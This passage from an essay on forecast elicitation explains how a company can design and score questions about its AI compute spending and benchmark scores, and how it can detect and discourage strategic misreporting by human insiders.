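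These numbers count independent outcomes, and there are far fewer of those than forecasts. Ben-David and colleagues collected 13,346 forecasts, but in only 40 surveys, and all the forecasts in a survey were for the same return. They estimate a standard error of 7.8 percentage points for their 36% figure, about what 38 independent forecasts would give. A company that asks four unrelated questions a year would need 50 years to collect 200 outcomes.

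Comparing named with anonymous reports avoids the wait. If insiders' medians have a standard deviation of $8bn and named insiders report $4bn more on average, the company would probably detect the difference with 64 people in each group. It should assign people to the groups at random. In Ben-David and colleagues' survey, executives at identified firms were about as optimistic as the whole sample, but they chose whether to give their names.

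Anonymity removes the motive to please a manager or look clever, but an insider who wants a bigger budget gains just as much from an anonymous forecast that the committee reads. Insiders may therefore be reporting strategically even if their anonymous and named forecasts match. People may also take less care when nobody knows who they are, so a difference between the two doesn't prove strategic reporting.

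Changing the stakes tests the budget motive more directly. The company could ask each insider to forecast spending in two similar regions, after randomly choosing which of that person's forecasts the committee will read and telling them which one. If everyone is honest, the forecasts that the committee reads should be no higher on average than the others. About 15 people would be enough to detect a $4bn difference if the gap between a person's two forecasts otherwise has a standard deviation of $5bn. This test is more reliable than comparing Federal Reserve presidents with and without a vote, because the random choice can't depend on what anyone knows. It works only if insiders believe that the committee will never see the other forecast.

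The shape of a report alone may reveal that an insider is being strategic. In the running example, an insider who gained from a higher mean under the CRPS put 5% of their probability at exactly $200bn, the limit of the range. Another, who wanted to avoid a review, reported just under the 20% that would trigger one. If 5% of honest answers would fall between 17% and 19%, and the trigger raises that share to 20%, the company would probably notice the cluster with about 40 answers. People's preference for round numbers could also produce a cluster, so the company should check whether it moves when the trigger does.

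Honest reports can also pile up at a limit, such as 100% on an easy benchmark, and a careful cheat will spread the probability out. Some odd answers suggest an honest mistake. Epoch found forecasts for RE-Bench above 1.82, the highest score it estimates to be possible, and suspects that the forecasters hadn't considered the maximum.

None of these tests can identify an insider who sincerely holds a belief that benefits them. They are better at detecting a problem in a group than at proving that one person misreported, and a company that punished people on this evidence would mostly punish honest mistakes. It is usually easier to write the question so that fewer people misread it or have a reason to misreport.

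### A question about compute spending

The company in the running example could ask: "How much cash will the company pay from 1 January to 31 December 2027 for AI chips, servers, data-centre construction and rented computing power?" It should name the source for the answer, such as a schedule that the finance department prepares from the audited accounts, and give last year's total on the same definition. It should also show how to count a hard case. For example, if the company signs a $10bn lease in November and pays $200m of it by the end of the year, only the $200m counts.

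An outside researcher who can't see those accounts could use capital expenditure from the company's annual report instead. That figure may include offices and exclude rented computing power, so the researcher should write "capital expenditure" rather than "compute" in the question.

The elicitor can test a question's wording by asking a few people what they think it means, or by asking for the same information in two ways. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers included two questions about the value of AI that should have had equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably. Asking respondents for a sentence of reasoning also helps. Epoch used such explanations to check whether people had confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the whole year, and the rest were too vague to tell.

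Spending could plausibly triple, so sensible bins are hard to set. It is easier to ask for three quantiles (10%, 50% and 90%) in dollars, on a scale from $0 to $200bn, with anything higher counted as $200bn. If the committee will act on the median, the quantile score also protects it against misreporting better than the CRPS would.

To pay the insider, the elicitor could add up the three quantile scores, whose total can't exceed 300, and offer a $1,000 prize that the insider wins with probability 1 − total/300. An honest insider with the usual belief would have a 97.1% chance of winning. Raising all three quantiles by $4bn would lower that chance by 0.2 percentage points, which reduces the expected payment by $2.

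Two dollars won't stop an insider who wants a bigger budget from biasing their forecast. But such a small incentive also gives insiders little reason to manipulate the outcome. Even someone who could make spending match their forecast exactly would gain only about $29, which is hardly enough to make them move billions of dollars of purchases into another year. The prize mostly rewards people for taking the question seriously, and the company can give them paid time to read the contracts.

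The elicitor then has to guard against strategic reports by choosing whom to ask. They could ask a dozen employees who know the plans but don't sign purchase orders or work in teams that depend on the compute budget. Everyone should declare large shareholdings and any bets on the outcome. The elicitor can ask the people who do sign the orders for their plans in a separate document, with no prize attached. If someone with a known stake has to take part, the company can subtract that stake from their payment under the compensation rules described earlier.

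One administrator outside the budget process should hold the individual answers under code numbers, so the company can pay people and compare their answers over several years. The committee should see only the group's median for each quantile, so managers can't find out who gave an unwelcome forecast.

Someone who isn't forecasting should decide how the question resolves. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland says he stayed anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. That is a reasonable precaution in a contest among volunteers, but when money is involved the resolver shouldn't compete at all. If the company merges with another or changes its accounting, the resolver should recalculate the total on the old definition, because cancelling the question could favour some forecasts over others.

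### A question about a benchmark score

The benchmark question needs more detail because people can change the test as well as the result. A suitable version might be: "What is the highest score that the benchmark's organizers will publish by 31 December 2027 for any publicly available model, on version 2 of the test, with their standard harness and one attempt per problem?"

Each part of that sentence prevents a problem that has already occurred. The 2025 survey took its starting score for FrontierMath, about 25%, from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model, but used Epoch's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%, for the final result. The RE-Bench result came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other recent models might have scored higher. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems keep changing, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its question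 will resolve to at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets, so a single easy set could decide the answer.

Asking what the organizers publish also keeps companies from influencing the result by staying silent. Some people forecast low scores on Cybench because they expected companies not to report strong hacking abilities. An elicitor couldn't separate their forecasts of what AI could do from their forecasts of what companies would report.

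Including every company's models reduces each insider's control over the result but also makes their private knowledge less useful. A company that mainly wants to know about its own next model should ask about that model, have an outside body run the test, and make the people who decide how to train it ineligible for the prize.

A score has to fall between 0% and 100%, so bins work well. The elicitor could offer five: below 60%, three bins of ten points each, and 90% or more. The ranked probability score (RPS) over the four boundaries can't exceed 4, so the chance of winning the prize can be 1 minus the RPS divided by 4. A researcher who thinks every score from 60% to 100% is equally likely would have an 84% chance of winning. If the company cares about the difference between 95% and 99%, it should split the top bin. If it will act when the chance of a score above 80% reaches some threshold,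 it should score that probability separately.

Everyone should answer within the same few days. In the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was too low before OpenAI announced o3 and slightly too high afterwards, so comparing early and late forecasters would partly have measured when they answered. The organizers reported separate rankings for the two periods and a combined one.

The question also needs a rule for what happens if the benchmark changes or disappears. In July 2025, the organizers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. The survey's final OSWorld result changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch had written its analysis. Another question in the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

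Cancelling a question when its benchmark is retired distorts forecasts if organizers are more likely to retire a benchmark when models do well on it. Suppose the researcher expects the organizers to retire the test as soon as a model passes 90%, and expects the elicitor to then cancel the question. The researcher gets no reward for forecasting scores above 90%, so the best median for them to report falls from 80% to 75%.

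A better rule is to use the highest score published before retirement, including the score that prompted the retirement. If problems are corrected, the elicitor could accept the new version if it changes no more than 5% of them, and otherwise use the last score on the old version. The 5% limit is arbitrary, but staff will know about it before they forecast.

### When the answer is years away

If 15% of staff leave each year, only 44% of those who make a five-year forecast will still be there when it resolves. Paying only current employees would therefore more than halve the expected reward for accuracy. It could also distort the forecasts, because staff are more likely to lose their jobs if spending collapses and so would have less reason to include that possibility in their reports. The company should promise to pay people who have left, and keep the money in an account that would survive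 the company's bankruptcy.

Even a guaranteed payment is a weaker incentive the later it is paid. At an interest rate of 5%, $1,000 paid in 24 years is worth about $310 today. Elicitors can add questions about next year to learn who forecasts well in the short run, but someone who predicts next year's spending accurately may know little about the 2040s.

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other before the outcome is known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward people for predicting the median forecast of another group. If each group expects the other to be honest and similarly informed, its members' own honest forecasts are good predictions of the other's median. In an experiment on questions whose answers the researchers could check, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the actual outcomes.

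The method suits outsiders better than insiders, because it works best when nobody has important private information or a shared stake, and insiders often have both. Suppose an insider reads the contracts and raises their median from $60bn to $70bn, but knows that the other group will report $60bn. At $1,000 per unit, they would lose $5,000 under the quantile score for reporting what they had learned. If everyone in the other group inflates their forecasts, an honest insider also gains by inflating theirs.

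Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread, as the dispute over Murphy and colleagues' question about "rapid" AI progress showed. It asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their expected share is

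0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

That is their best answer under squared error, while under absolute error it would be 20%. Most readers wanted to know a different number, the 10%. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of working any of this out.

An advantage of asking about the panel is that the elicitor can count the panelists' votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The solution is to ask separately for the forecaster's own probability, which is not scored, and for the share of panelists who will vote "rapid", which is scored when the panel votes. The elicitor could also ask how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid, which would show how far the forecaster trusts the panel.

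The panel's question about artificial general intelligence is also decided by a vote, and resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. The definition requires the system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by 2050. Many of the people who vote may not be on the panel yet, and any current panelists who vote will be judging their own forecasts. An elicitor who pays for such forecasts should have a separate group vote.
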